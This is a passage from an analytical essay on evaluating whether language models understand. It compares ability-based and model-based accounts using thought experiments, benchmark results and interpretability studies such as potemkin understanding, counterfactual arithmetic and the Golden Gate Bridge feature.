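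They also treat low scores differently. If a model scores 20% because it refuses most questions, Harding and Sharadin would discard the refusals and look at the rest. Voudouris and colleagues would treat refusing as a propensity and measure it separately by varying the incentives. If the cause is a poor prompt, Harding and Sharadin would count success with a better prompt as proof of the ability. Voudouris and colleagues allow prompt clarity, thinking time and tools to count as further features of the situation, so the low score would still correctly describe what the model does with the poor prompt.

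An evaluator can combine the two methods by changing the wording and the difficulty in the same experiment. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does something similar with chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. It puts the questions in matched pairs and measures *invariance*, the share of pairs on which the model is right both times or wrong both times. The results for GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, were:

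| Chain length | Accuracy | Invariance | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| 1,024 | 73.1% | 67.3% | 56.8% |

On the longest chains, GPT-4.1 got exactly one of the two answers right in about a third of the pairs. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because each such pair still adds one correct answer. Invariance can also mislead, because a weak model may get both questions wrong in the same way. The share of pairs with two right answers is therefore the most useful of the three figures. The results support the claim that GPT-4.1 can usually follow chains of up to 128, where its accuracy was at least 94% and its invariance at least 87.9%. The invariance of Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, fell from 95% on chains of 4 to 79% on chains of 8.

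## Accounts of understanding as an ability, and their rivals

GPT-4.1 can usually follow a chain of 128 statements about what is in front of what. Someone might accept this and still doubt that the model understands what "in front of" means. That doubt makes sense only if understanding is more than the ability to do such tasks.

Philosophers asked the same question about people before language models existed. Most start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or causes fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining by looking, without any idea why. The entry also separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which conspiracy theorists may have strongly. Philosophers disagree about what "grasping" a connection is.

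In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two families. On an *ability-based account*, understanding something consists in being able to do certain things with it, such as predicting or explaining it. On a *model-based account*, it consists in having the right internal representations or processes. Either account can add requirements about the system's history or its conscious experience. Chen and colleagues don't choose between them, but they want anyone who claims that a system understands something to say which account they mean.

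### Which abilities understanding requires

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, and later philosophers extended the idea to understanding. On this view, a person understands the word "bottle" if she can use it appropriately in different contexts. As Chen and colleagues report, Wittgenstein denied that this ability requires any particular representation in the head.

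The philosopher of science James Woodward emphasised what-if questions. Someone who understands a thermostat can say what would happen if its sensor were next to a radiator: the heating would switch off too early and the rest of the room would stay cold. Critics object that this doesn't work for mathematics, where nothing could have been otherwise. The question "What if the square root of 2 were a fraction?" is hard to make sense of. But a student can still ask about similar cases, and a student who understands the usual proof can say why it also works for the square root of 3 and fails for the square root of 4.

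Alison Hills gives a longer list of the abilities involved in understanding *why* something is so. Suppose an iron gate rusted because its paint flaked off and rain reached the metal. A person who understands why can follow someone else's explanation of the rust and give one in her own words. She can reason from the flaked paint and the rain to the rust, and from the rust back to its cause. She can also reason in both directions about similar cases, such as a bicycle chain that rusted after losing its oil. Memorising the explanation for the gate isn't enough, because it doesn't explain the rust on the chain.

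Other philosophers have proposed different abilities. Henk de Regt holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its typical consequences without calculating exactly. Jeremy Avigad lists abilities involved in understanding a mathematical proof, including filling in missing details, outlining the proof and saying where it uses each assumption. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's abilities are too narrow for morality, partly because they leave out the importance of first-hand experience. It proposes instead that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), Stuart replaces abilities with skills, which people can learn and partly control, and requires that people be responsible for having these skills.

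In the most general version of the ability-based account, someone understands a subject if she has enough of the abilities appropriate to it, and the context determines which abilities those are. Its defenders have two main arguments against defining understanding by mental states.

Nobody can observe another person's mental states directly. Teachers judge whether a student understands geometry by what she says and does, including any description she gives of the pictures in her mind.

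Second, we can tell which mental states are the right ones only by considering what they enable people to do. If a brilliant mathematician turned out to have very unusual mental images, we would conclude that such images can also go with understanding, not that she had never understood mathematics.

The first argument is weaker for AI models than for people, because researchers with access to a model can record its internal activity exactly and alter it. The second applies equally to both, because even a complete record of a model's activity doesn't show which part counts as understanding.

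### A table that outscores a formula

Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the time in a table of past measurements. The other calculates the distance from the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of 2 seconds, the formula gives 19.6 metres. A real object falls slightly less far because of air resistance, which the formula ignores. On a test, the table gets 83% of the answers right and the formula 76%.

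Two imaginary scientists agree on all these facts. Dr Benchmark says the table understands falling objects better, because it scored higher. Dr Decode says the formula does, because it captures how distance depends on time.

They disagree about how performance relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks that performance at least partly *constitutes* understanding, while Dr Decode thinks that it is only *evidence* of it. In football, scoring more goals than the other side is what winning consists in, whereas cheering from the home fans is only evidence that the home side won. Each account of understanding treats some facts in the first way and others in the second:

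| | Ability-based account | Model-based account |
|---|---|---|
| The system answers correctly | Part of what understanding is | Evidence of the right internal structure |
| The system contains the right formula | Evidence that it will also answer new questions correctly | Part of what understanding is |

Law examiners usually treat a good mark on the bar exam as evidence that a candidate also has knowledge and abilities the exam doesn't test directly. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could score in the top 10%, but this inference rests on experience with human candidates and may not hold for a language model.

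Supporters of an ability-based account don't have to agree with Dr Benchmark. The 83% measures one ability, predicting distances for the times on the test, and the accounts of Woodward, Hills and de Regt all require more. The formula can show how much further an object would fall in twice the time (four times as far) for any starting time, whereas the table can do so only if it contains both times. Neither program can predict what would happen on the Moon, because each takes only a time as input and someone would have to change g by hand. Neither can explain anything, so by Hills's standard neither understands why objects fall as they do. The formula program also fails de Regt's test, since all it does is calculate exactly. On these accounts the formula does better than the table but has very little understanding.

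### Searle's room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of instructions. Messages in Chinese arrive, and he follows the instructions to send back appropriate replies. People outside would think he understood Chinese, but Searle says the man doesn't. If Searle is right, understanding requires more than performance.

One answer is that the man has only part of the relevant ability. He can't reply without the book, so if anything in the story can converse in Chinese, it is the man and the book together. Even with the book, he lacks other abilities that go with knowing a language, such as acting on what a message says. If a message warned him that the building was on fire, he would send back a suitable reply but wouldn't know to leave.

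Searle later wrote that running a program isn't enough for "consciousness or intentionality". Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, take this as a sign that disputes about machine understanding are often about consciousness. They imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels on every possible language test but seems to have no experiences. Z has functional understanding, their term for performing a task at least as well as a human expert, but lacks conscious understanding, which also requires subjective experience. Two people could know everything about Z's code and behaviour and still disagree about whether it understands. Another benchmark wouldn't settle their disagreement, because Z would pass it.

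Their diagnosis fits some of these disputes, but it leaves out intentionality, the second half of Searle's phrase. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and one could argue, without mentioning consciousness, that the man doesn't understand Chinese because the symbols aren't about anything for him. Functional understanding is also an odd standard for people, because it implies that chess programs understand chess but most human players don't.

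Whether understanding requires experience may depend on what is being understood. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't yet had the experience, not that she has the wrong definition of the word. It would be much stranger to say that nobody can understand falling objects without having fallen.

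Requiring a particular history for understanding would rule out some systems that have the right abilities and internal structure. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met another patient, Alex B., but sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state, so it would presumably do equally well with either patient. Anyone who thinks it understands only Alex must be basing that on its history. In the physics example, this requirement could even favour the table, since its entries may come from measurements of real falling objects, though a connection to those particular falls hardly amounts to understanding gravity.

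### Block's machine and the reply from new cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that finds its replies in enormous look-up tables. It could seem as intelligent as a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptical view on which language models approximate this machine, matching statistical patterns in text without grasping any of the concepts or facts behind them.

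Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that such a machine would eventually fail, because people can produce an unlimited number of meaningful sentences and a finite memory can store only some of them. This doesn't fully answer Block, because any real conversation has a limited length. The number of possible conversations is therefore finite, and a large enough table could in principle cover them all.

However, no one could build that table, because even with only ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10^100 possible 100-word texts, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block's machine therefore shows at most that a system could in principle perform well without understanding. A real system that converses well on almost any subject must be doing something other than pure look-up, although it may still have memorised the questions in a particular test.

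A more practical problem for ability-based accounts is that passing a finite test may not establish a general ability. Evaluators face the same problem when they infer capability from a score. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes another shortcut that helped BERT, the early language model whose success at judging inferences came mostly from simple rules. BERT did almost as well as people at picking which of two statements fitted an argument, but words such as "not" helped predict the right one. When researchers changed the items to remove these clues, BERT did no better than random guessing.

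On an ability-based account, understanding consists in doing well across the whole range of relevant cases. The original test covered a narrow and misleading part of that range, so an ability theorist can deny that BERT understood the arguments before the researchers changed the items. Defenders of the account treat lucky guesses and answers learned by rote in the same way. They say the person lacks understanding because they would get other questions wrong, so there is no need to look for something missing behind the right answers.

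New cases also distinguish the table from the formula. Suppose the original test used only times listed in the table, which has no answer for any others, and the formula still scores 76% on unlisted times. If a tenth of the items use unlisted times, the table's score falls from 83% to about 75%, just below the formula's. If half do, it falls to about 42%.

But the table program would pass many of these tests if it were changed slightly to estimate missing distances from the two nearest entries. Without air resistance, an object falls 4.9 metres in 1 second and 19.6 metres in 2 seconds, so for 1.5 seconds the program would give the halfway value of 12.25 metres, while the formula gives 11.03 metres. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the estimates would be within about 1.2 centimetres of the formula's. A test on new times within the table's range would hardly distinguish the two programs.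 The evaluator would have to ask about times beyond the last entry, and she would think to do so only if she suspected that the program used a table.

Opponents can therefore say that the reply that appeals to new cases reintroduces internal structure. Evaluators have to decide which changes to the questions ought to matter, and Chen and colleagues ask whether such decisions already rely on assumptions about how the system represents the subject. They also point out that inspecting the system's internals can justify a conclusion about untested cases. An evaluator can't test every case, but if she finds the formula in the program, she has a reason to expect the same accuracy on the rest, at least where air resistance is small.

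The ability theorist can accept all of this, because the formula is still only evidence of performance on the untested cases. On both accounts, real systems should be investigated in much the same way, by testing varied new cases and looking inside where possible. The accounts differ when two systems would behave identically in every possible case but work differently, as a person and Block's machine might.

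### Evidence from inside the model

Model-based accounts can explain what is wrong with the table even when it gives the same answers as the formula. The formula represents how distance depends on time, while the table only lists results that follow from that relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a representation to a map of Manhattan, through which a reader understands the layout of the streets.

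AI researchers look for similar structures, which they call world models. Chen and colleagues describe a language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity, even though the training data never included it. Another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. Because this evidence against the model came from its predictions, it was also evidence about performance.

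Having the right representation isn't enough for understanding if the system never uses it. Suppose a scan showed that a student's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but she regularly misapplies it. Few teachers would say she understands the law. Likewise, an unused pattern of activity in an AI model doesn't amount to understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz take this objection seriously and require a representation to play a causal role in what the model does. Their main example is a *feature*, a pattern in a model's internal activity, that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The evidence that it represents the Golden Gate Bridge came in three stages:

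1. The feature became active when text in various languages referred to the bridge, even without naming it, and when the model saw pictures of it.
2. It reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly at most.
3. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model steered every conversation towards the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it claimed to be the bridge.

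The third stage shows that the feature affects the model's output. This is weaker evidence of understanding than Beckmann and Queloz suggest, because the intervention made the model say something false, whereas their own standard requires the feature to help explain the model's successes. A more direct test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model gets worse at questions about the Golden Gate Bridge but not at questions about other bridges.

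The method that found the feature is also open to doubt. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that separates a model's overlapping patterns of activity into simpler parts. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the parts it finds sometimes fail to generalise to new data, split one concept into several, or reflect statistical accidents.

They treat features like this one as a basis for conceptual understanding, the lowest of three levels. The second level, understanding the state of the world, requires connections between features, such as a link between the bridge and San Francisco. At the highest level, principled understanding, a model replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them.

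Something like this replacement of a table with a formula happens during *grokking*. For a long time the model appears only to memorise its training examples. Then it abruptly starts to do well on examples it hasn't seen, and measures of its internal complexity usually fall. On ability-based accounts too, the model can be said to gain understanding at this point, because it does better on new examples. The internal evidence helps to explain the improvement.

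Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that language models always work this way. The same model may apply a general rule to one question, use a crude shortcut on the next and repeat a memorised passage on a third. Evidence that it understands one subject is therefore weak evidence that it understands another.

Beckmann and Queloz require representations to contribute to what a system does, which brings abilities into a model-based account. The reply from new cases similarly brought internal structure into an ability-based account. In *Why We Care about Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann combine the two more openly. They argue that people value understanding because it supports robust competence, and use it to decide whom to trust and learn from. On their account, understanding supports this competence through internal models that are accurate but compressed enough for people to store and pass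 on. The formula for falling objects fits this description well because it takes up one line, a teacher can explain it in a lesson, and it covers times that nobody has measured.

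## How prompts, tools and difficulty affect a judgement of understanding

On an ability-based account, whether a model understands something depends on what it can do, so prompts, tools and item difficulty affect the judgement of understanding as well as the score. Anyone making that judgement also has to decide which system understands, and how deeply.

### Worked examples that teach or reveal

In base 9, the columns of a number stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones. To add 27 and 62, you add 7 and 2 to get nine, write 0 and carry 1, then add 2, 6 and the carried 1 to get nine again, so the answer is 100. Suppose a model gets 20% of such sums right when the prompt only names the base, and 80% when the prompt also includes eight worked sums. The model may already have known base 9 and needed the examples only to see what the evaluator wanted, or it may have learned base 9 from them. *Prompting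 is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) points out that examples in a prompt can correct a model's errors but also let it learn, so the higher score fits both explanations.

An evaluator could investigate with a second set of examples containing only base-9 sums without carrying, such as 21 + 34 = 55. These sums are the same in base 10, so they show the layout but not when to carry. If they also raise the score to 80% on sums that do need carrying, the model already knew the rule.

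If only the examples with carrying help, the evaluator can test how much the model can learn from eight examples. She invents a rule that can't have appeared in the model's training data, such as carrying at nine in the first column and at seven in the second, and supplies eight worked sums that follow it. If the model also gets 80% right with this rule, eight examples are enough to teach a rule of this kind, and its success in base 9 isn't evidence that it already knew base 9. If it stays near 20%, it probably knew base 9 and needed a reminder. This test works only if the invented rule is about as hard to apply as base 9.

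A model that learned base 9 from examples in the prompt can do the sums, so an ability theorist has no reason to deny that it understands base 9 for the rest of the conversation, just as a pupil who learned it this morning does. The pupil will remember the lesson later, but the model's parameters haven't changed, so it will fail again without the examples. Any claim about what the model understands therefore has to mention the prompt.

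Prompts can also give a model a method for answering. *CounterBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 100% of a set of basic what-if questions correctly with a special prompting method. What-if questions are central to Woodward's account of understanding, so the result is relevant to judging whether GPT-4o understands. It shows that GPT-4o can answer these questions when given a suitable procedure. An evaluator would need to test it without one before crediting it with finding the procedure itself.

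### Which system understands when there is a tool

Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people make claims about understanding, and give examples for humans and AI.

| Level | What it includes | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | A general type of system | Do human beings understand language? | Do LLMs understand language? |
| Trained system | A particular system after training | Do graduates of a language institute understand English? | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? |
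| Embedded system | A trained system with resources it can use as it works | Do graduates with pencil and paper understand first-order logic? | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems with the help of a human's prompts? |
| Distributed system | Several systems or resources taken together | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? | Do GPT-4 and the human, as a unit, understand logic problems? |

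Suppose a student can write out a forty-line proof on paper but loses her place when she tries it in her head. Most teachers would say she understands logic even without the paper, because the paper only stores lines she worked out herself. The student with her paper is an embedded system, and the understanding is hers. If she instead types the problem into a proof-finding program, she can hand in the same forty lines without following any of them. She and the program might together count as a distributed system that understands logic, but that wouldn't show that she understands it herself.

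To find out what a tool contributes, an evaluator can give it to someone who knows no logic. If that person's proofs are as good as the student's, the tool explains their quality. The evaluator can also introduce a fault, for example by making the tool drop a line from each proof, and see whether the student notices the gap. Both tests work for AI models. A model that accepts a calculator's answer of 120 for 300 × 40 understands less about multiplication than one that redoes the calculation.

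The code interpreter couldn't have determined what to calculate in the hidden-formula problems, so the programs the models wrote are some evidence that the models understood the problems.

Chen and colleagues note that some commercial products send each question to one of several models without telling the user which one. An outsider who tests such a product can make claims only about the product as a whole.

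### Degrees of understanding

Understanding comes in degrees, and harder questions don't always require more of it. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, propose to measure the degree with three types of question. Here is how they might apply to a weight bouncing on a spring:

- *What-questions* test whether someone has the relevant information, from memory or from a source such as a database. What is a spring constant?
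- *Why-questions* ask for an explanation. Why does a heavier weight bounce more slowly?
- *What-if questions* test whether someone can use the explanation. What would happen to the time of each bounce if the spring were four times as stiff? (It would halve.) What if the spring broke?

Barman and colleagues regard what-if questions as the highest level, but these aren't always the hardest to answer. Almost anyone can say what happens if the spring breaks, but few can recall the spring constant of a particular car's suspension or calculate the time of a bounce to ten decimal places in their heads. Items can be hard because they involve an obscure fact, a long calculation or an awkward format, none of which requires a deeper grasp of springs. The difficulty parameter in item response theory combines all of these, so a model that solves harder items doesn't necessarily understand the subject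 more deeply.

According to Chen and colleagues, deeper understanding on an ability-based account means better or broader performance. On a model-based account, it may mean having more basic principles. For example, Newton's laws of motion are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion because Kepler's laws follow from them. On either account, an evaluator testing for deeper understanding should vary the situation, perhaps by hanging the weight from two springs, instead of asking for more decimal places.

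The three types of question may not form a strict order either. The program that calculates how far an object falls can work out what would happen if the fall lasted twice as long, but it can't explain anything. This counts against Barman and colleagues' argument that anyone who can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions.

They suggest adding up the correct answers with different weights for different questions, so the result depends on the weights. Suppose one model gets 90% of the what-questions, 60% of the why-questions and 30% of the what-if questions right, and another gets 70%, 60% and 50%. With equal weights, both score 60%. If why-questions count double and what-if questions triple, the first model scores 50% and the second 57%.

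### Pass marks and sample sizes

Someone who wants a yes-or-no verdict has to choose a pass mark. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding as performance over a *scope*, which is a set of questions together with the probability of asking each one. Natural rewordings of a question belong to the scope as well. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

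- its average score over the scope is at least a chosen passing grade, such as 0.7;
- its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is below a chosen limit, such as 0.001.

"I don't know" can be a good answer to an unsolved math problem but may be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1.

Most scopes are too large to test in full, so the evaluator must draw questions at random. By the rule of three, an evaluator who finds no ridiculous answers in about 3,000 questions (3/0.001) can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below 0.001. At Leyton-Brown and Shoham's price of $10 for a person to judge each answer, the test would cost about $30,000. A test that allows one ridiculous answer would need about 4,740 questions. Checking the average score takes far fewer questions. A system that averages 0.9 on 100 questions passes with 95% confidence if the passing grade is 0.81 or lower.

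These calculations show how many questions a given standard requires but not which standard to use. Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out that we would judge a tenth-grader's understanding of arithmetic differently from that of a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal. Barman and colleagues also allow thresholds to vary with the context and concede that people may disagree about them. The scope matters as much as the passing grade. If the passing grade were 60%, models A and B from the discussion of benchmark mixes would both pass if 90% of the questions were easy, but only B would pass if half were easy.

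Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time met their standard for understanding only in very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, because the models gave too many ridiculous answers on other subjects.

An evaluator needs fewer questions if the system can explain its answers. Suppose half of the questions in scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. If the system states a correct procedure for multiplication, the evaluator can give it credit for all the multiplication questions and use the whole sample on literature. This assumes that the system used the procedure and would apply it reliably to every other multiplication question. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call this assumption optimistic, and Apple's puzzles give reason to doubt it, because models failed the larger ones even when the prompt included the method.

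### Models that define a concept and misapply it

*CORE* (2025) found that models that failed a mathematics exercise could usually still describe the underlying concept correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly stated a theorem about the roots of polynomials that it had failed to use properly.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied this gap with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a small set of questions, which they call a *keystone*, can rule all of them out. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will reveal the mistake when asked for a definition. If a model can answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other uses of the concept wrong, it has what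 they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

The researchers used definitions as the keystones. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to decide whether something was an example of the concept, to write an example under certain constraints, and to edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. The table shows how often models failed these tasks for concepts they had defined correctly.

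| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper's own failure rates for classifying are twice as high, because it rescales them so that guessing counts as 100% failure. A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the results look worse. The post then halves all three columns, although the paper says it doubled only the classification figures. The post's failure rates of about 20% for writing and editing are therefore too low.

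The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding correct classifications to the keystone, but this improved the models' performance on further questions only modestly. The post also criticises the lack of a human comparison group. Without one, nobody knows how often people who understand the concepts would fail these tasks.

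Some of the tasks look hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. In game theory, an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Models had to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number in the table. A person who understands the idea could easily make a mistake. For the psychological biases, the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post, so a model that agreed with a dissenting psychologist was marked wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard, and give examples of mistakes that no human who understood the concept would make. In one, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. But a few examples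 can't show how many of the failures were of this kind.

Item response theory can't easily settle the matter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* results table covers 4,023 items and 11 models, but only 15% of its cells are filled. On average, each item has results from fewer than two models, which is too few to estimate its difficulty.

A second experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues doesn't depend on human judgements. They asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which one it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in only about 2%. Better consistency didn't mean better use of the concepts. In the table, R1 classifies slightly better than V3 but edits much worse.

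No one seems to have repeated the whole experiment on the latest models, but a related study covers more recent ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a falsified version of each. All five were much better at spotting the false definitions than at accepting the true ones, although the researchers had expected them to accept the correct definitions and miss the subtle errors. Asking for reasoning didn't consistently help.

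Ejaz and colleagues see this mostly as a bias towards rejecting definitions, with Opus 4.6 as a lenient exception. Such a bias can hide an ability, because a model that can tell the two versions apart may still reject correct definitions if its standard for "correct" is too high. The prompt may have encouraged this because it has a space for the definition but no separate one for the term, and rejecting a definition is reasonable when it's unclear which term is being defined. An evaluator could remove most of the bias by showing the model the term with both versions and asking which is right. If accuracy remained low, that would be much stronger evidence that the model lacks understanding.

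### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

The base 9 example comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested whether models could still do familiar tasks when the rules changed. The 11 tasks included adding in other bases, running Python programs in which lists start at 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They also checked whether each model had understood the change, for example by asking which number comes after a given one in base 9.

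GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but all four models did consistently worse under the new rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from almost perfect to almost zero. When GPT-3.5 wrote programs to draw objects, 99% of its programs for upright objects were valid, compared with 62% for upside-down ones. Most results were still better than chance, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

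The unfamiliar versions may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 tend to have more digits and that base 11 requires an extra symbol. But the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 needs six extra symbols, so the models probably found it easier than base 11 because they had seen more of it in training.

Their other evidence for memorisation is weaker. GPT-4's accuracy fell more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as the numbers got longer, which they attribute to memorised answers. A model that never memorised a sum could produce the same pattern if it made fewer mistakes per digit in base 10. For example, if it got each digit right 99% of the time in base 10 and 80% in base 9, going from two digits to four would lower its accuracy from 98% to 96% in base 10, but from 64% to 41% in base 9.

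GPT-4 improved in the unfamiliar bases when given up to 16 worked sums in the prompt, but the gains levelled off while the gap with base 10 was still substantial for bases 9, 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues concede that a better prompt might narrow the gap further. They suspect, without having tested it, that people would also do worse under new rules if they were short of time but could adapt if they had enough.

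*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that changing the base tests only part of what-if reasoning. Suppose you know that pens cost £2 each and delivery costs £3, and you have to work out the price of eight pens. You only need to put a new number into a known rule, as in base 9. Now suppose you know that five pens cost £13 including delivery, and have to say what eight would have cost. You first have to infer the delivery charge. The answer is £19 both times, but the second question needs an extra step. The paper compares the two types of question on school arithmetic problems:

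| Model | Known rule | Hidden fact to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1% | 82.2% |

The extra step may account for much of the difference, so lower scores on questions with a hidden fact don't by themselves show a weaker grasp of what-if questions.

These models date from 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that reasoning models do much better on related tasks, but are still more accurate when the correct output is more probable text. Familiarity therefore still affects the results, but less than it did in 2023.

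On an ability-based account, a model that adds perfectly in base 10 but badly in base 9 has a limited understanding of addition. How much the limit matters depends on what the model is claimed to understand. Many adults have never added in base 9, and few people would say those adults don't understand addition. But base 9 is an obvious test of the claim that a model understands how number systems work.

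### The same results on a model-based account

A model-based theorist would treat all these scores as evidence about what is inside the model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) shows how indirect such evidence is with the example of a woman called Maha, who may find her way well or badly whether or not she has a map. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that researchers suspect that a language model's good score may hide a lack of competence, but seldom that a bad score may hide competence.

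When GPT-4o defines a rhyme scheme and then fails to follow it, an ability theorist can say it has one ability and lacks another. A model-based theorist can explain the failure in at least two ways. GPT-4o may have a single representation of the rhyme scheme that it fails to use when it writes, or it may produce definitions and poems by separate mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz find separate mechanisms plausible, since they think any understanding in language models is spread across a "motley mix of mechanisms". If suppressing one pattern of activity made the model worse at both defining the scheme and judging poems, but at nothing else, that would be evidence of a shared representation.

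A model might have a general procedure for addition that can be set to any base, or one that works only in base 10. Worked examples in base 9 could either change the setting of a general procedure the model already has or lead it to imitate the examples without one. Finding the general procedure at work before the prompt contained any examples would be good evidence that the examples revealed an understanding of addition.

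The two theorists could also disagree about tools. If a model always passes sums to a calculator, the combined system can add reliably, and an ability theorist can credit it with some understanding of addition. A model-based theorist would first ask whether anything in the system represents what addition is, and a calculator that simply follows a circuit may not do so.
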